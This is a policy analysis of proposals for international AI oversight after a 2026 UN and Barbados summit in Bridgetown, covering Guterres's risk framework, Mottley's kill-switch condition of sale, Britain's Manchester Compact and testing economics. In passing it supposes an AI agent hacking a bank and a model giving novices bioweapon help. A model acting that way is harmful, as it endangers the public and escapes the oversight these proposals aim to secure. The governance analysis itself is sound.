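Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" with common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted members to develop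 the framework within a year.

A year is very short, given that the UN took about six months just to appoint the members of its Panel after the General Assembly agreed to create it. The Panel has no power over anyone. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade governments. The General Assembly could adopt a framework without American support, but its resolutions would not bind companies or states.

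Part of the attraction for smaller countries is being included. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on AI in July had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. Decisions about American and Chinese models affect these countries, but they have had almost no influence on those decisions.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that an AI developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank there, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of the sale.

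A kill switch would be technically simple for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it would not work on downloaded models. Anthropic showed in June that a developer can turn off a model for everyone. A switch would protect Barbados from a faulty product used in its own hospitals or banks, but not from an agent run from another country. Barbados is also a tiny market, so a developer might give up the sale rather than provide a switch. Caribbean governments would have a better chance of getting one if they negotiated together.

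Mottley also said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed that regions share pools of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, so each country would have a basic level of computing power.

A small country can already do some useful testing. Suppose a Caribbean team wants to know whether five public chatbots give safe medical advice in four local languages. With 500 questions in each language, it would need to grade 10,000 answers. If two nurses each read every answer, at 60 an hour, the grading would take about 333 hours in total, or just over four working weeks for each nurse. The team might find errors that a much richer institute in London would not look for.

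The same team could not find out whether one of those models helps people make a biological weapon, because that would require specialists and a version of the model without safeguards, which developers give to very few testers. A small state therefore needs its own tests for local problems, but for the most serious dangers it mainly needs a right to know what others have found. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, which would help with local testing but would not give anyone a right to results.

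### Britain's plan for the G20

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham says he hopes to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to achieve a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under the compact, people could tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage those risks. He also wants the public to be able to trust that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

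Burnham announced this on 30 November, after talks with AISI and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He said that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham is also offering AISI's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluation.

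Britain has good reason to work through standards, because it has an experienced institute but most of the companies it wants to influence are based abroad. The G20 is also a sensible place to try, because the United States and China are both members and neither had signed the Call or the Declaration when those documents were published. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States can remove anything that resembles global governance. Burnham's compact could survive those negotiations better than the September Call, because independent experts could check a developer's work without a new institution.

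Burnham is asking other countries to agree that independent experts can check developers, but his own government has no legal power to make a developer let AISI test a model. A British law requiring such access would make the proposal more convincing, though Britain would still struggle to enforce it against a company that the US government had told to refuse.

### Who would gain or lose information

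The proposals would change who knows about a dangerous model, even where they would not change who can stop it.

| Plan | Who would learn more | Who could still withhold results |
|---|---|---|
| September Call | Independent evaluators, and governments that share incident reports | Developers and evaluators, since it sets no rule on publishing tests |
| Paris Declaration | Anyone who reads the public repository | Whoever decides which findings are sensitive |
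| Guterres's framework | Mainly countries without an institute | Still to be negotiated |
| Manchester Compact | Governments, the public and independent experts | Still to be negotiated |
| Delangue's agent traces | Researchers and companies that defend against attacks | Whoever edits the traces |
| American position | Those whom American agencies choose to tell | American agencies and developers |

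The American government has the most to lose if Britain, Japan and the EU test new models at the same time as its agencies. The June executive order encourages developers to show those agencies new models first, which gives them time to repair weaknesses in their own systems. A hostile government that learned of the same weaknesses could use them to attack. This is a better argument for limiting who sees the details than for keeping allies away from the models.

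If China and the United States opened their models to joint testing, China would probably learn more than it revealed, because its developers already publish many of their best models, while the leading American ones are mostly closed. Also covering unpublished models would make the exchange fairer but might make it less attractive to China.

Companies would lose some control over the timing and wording of bad news. If a developer must publish every agent trace, its staff may log less or avoid writing down their suspicions, leaving even its own safety team less informed. Developers let AISI test models without misuse filters partly because they trust it with the results, and they might give it less access if it had to pass everything to the whole G20. Governments could reduce both problems by sharing conclusions widely and restricting the raw records to a few testers.

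### What a body without the United States or China could do

A body that could test only its members' models would cover 67% of the notable AI models in the UN Panel's count for 2025 if China did not join, 45% if the United States did not, and 12% if neither did. It would probably cover an even smaller share of frontier models, because fewer companies make them.

But a body can also test models from countries that have not joined. Anyone may test models that can be downloaded, and the best of these are only some months behind closed frontier models in AISI's cyber tests. The members could divide this work, test in more languages, and publish comparable results. The tests would show them what criminals might soon be able to do with models that nobody can withdraw, and hospitals and banks could prepare.

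The members could also set conditions for sale. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, 30% of it in member countries, and each new version of its model raises sales there by a tenth. The members require four weeks of independent testing before a new version goes on sale. Customers can keep using the old version while they wait, so each delay costs the developer only the added sales, about $46 million. Five new versions a year would bring the cost to about $230 million. If the developer left those markets to avoid the tests, it would lose $6 billion a year.

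The developer would therefore have a strong reason to cooperate. The EU relies on similar leverage, and a larger group could use it with less fear of American tariffs on any one member. This leverage fails if Washington forbids the company to hand over the model. Members would then have to do without the newest American models or drop their condition, and most would probably drop it. Models without safeguards would be the hardest to get because Washington most wants to protect them.

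Some members would also have leverage over hardware. The Netherlands and Japan, which both signed the Paris Declaration, could in theory limit exports to the chip industry of a country that refused all testing, though they are unlikely to do this to the United States.

Without the United States and China, an international body could not see what American and Chinese developers use internally or stop a training run in either country. It also could not assure either country that the other was limiting its AI development, which is the main purpose of the stricter treaties. Setting up such a body as a smaller IAEA would be a mistake because its inspectors would have very little to inspect.

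The body might still attract the United States and China later. China and France did not join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons until 1992, 22 years after it took effect. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because the United States and the Soviet Union were members from the start. A group of middle powers would have to offer something that both Washington and Beijing wanted, perhaps tests that each would trust more than the other's. That would take years of competent work, so there is a case for starting before either is ready to join.

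### The example finding under the 2026 proposals

Suppose the company in country A has signed the Paris Declaration and learns that its model gives novices substantial help towards making a biological weapon. The Declaration does not require it to shut the model down. The company can keep the full report out of the public repository by treating it as sensitive. If it regards the finding as a precursor signal, it may warn country C, where the product is on sale, and perhaps do so within days. Country C therefore depends on the company's judgement of what is worth reporting.

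If the institution in the September Call existed and had set a suitable threshold, governments would meet to discuss the finding. Country B, which hosts the computers, and the country where the outbreak might start could both attend. The governments could ask for a second test and agree on what to tell hospitals. But if country A were the United States and had stayed outside the institution, the others might be unable to check the result because they had no access to the version that its testers used.

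Under Mottley's condition of sale, country C could cut off the model without waiting for the company or country A. That would protect people in country C from someone using the product there. The person in the fourth country could keep using the model unless that country's government could also cut it off and knew it had a reason to.
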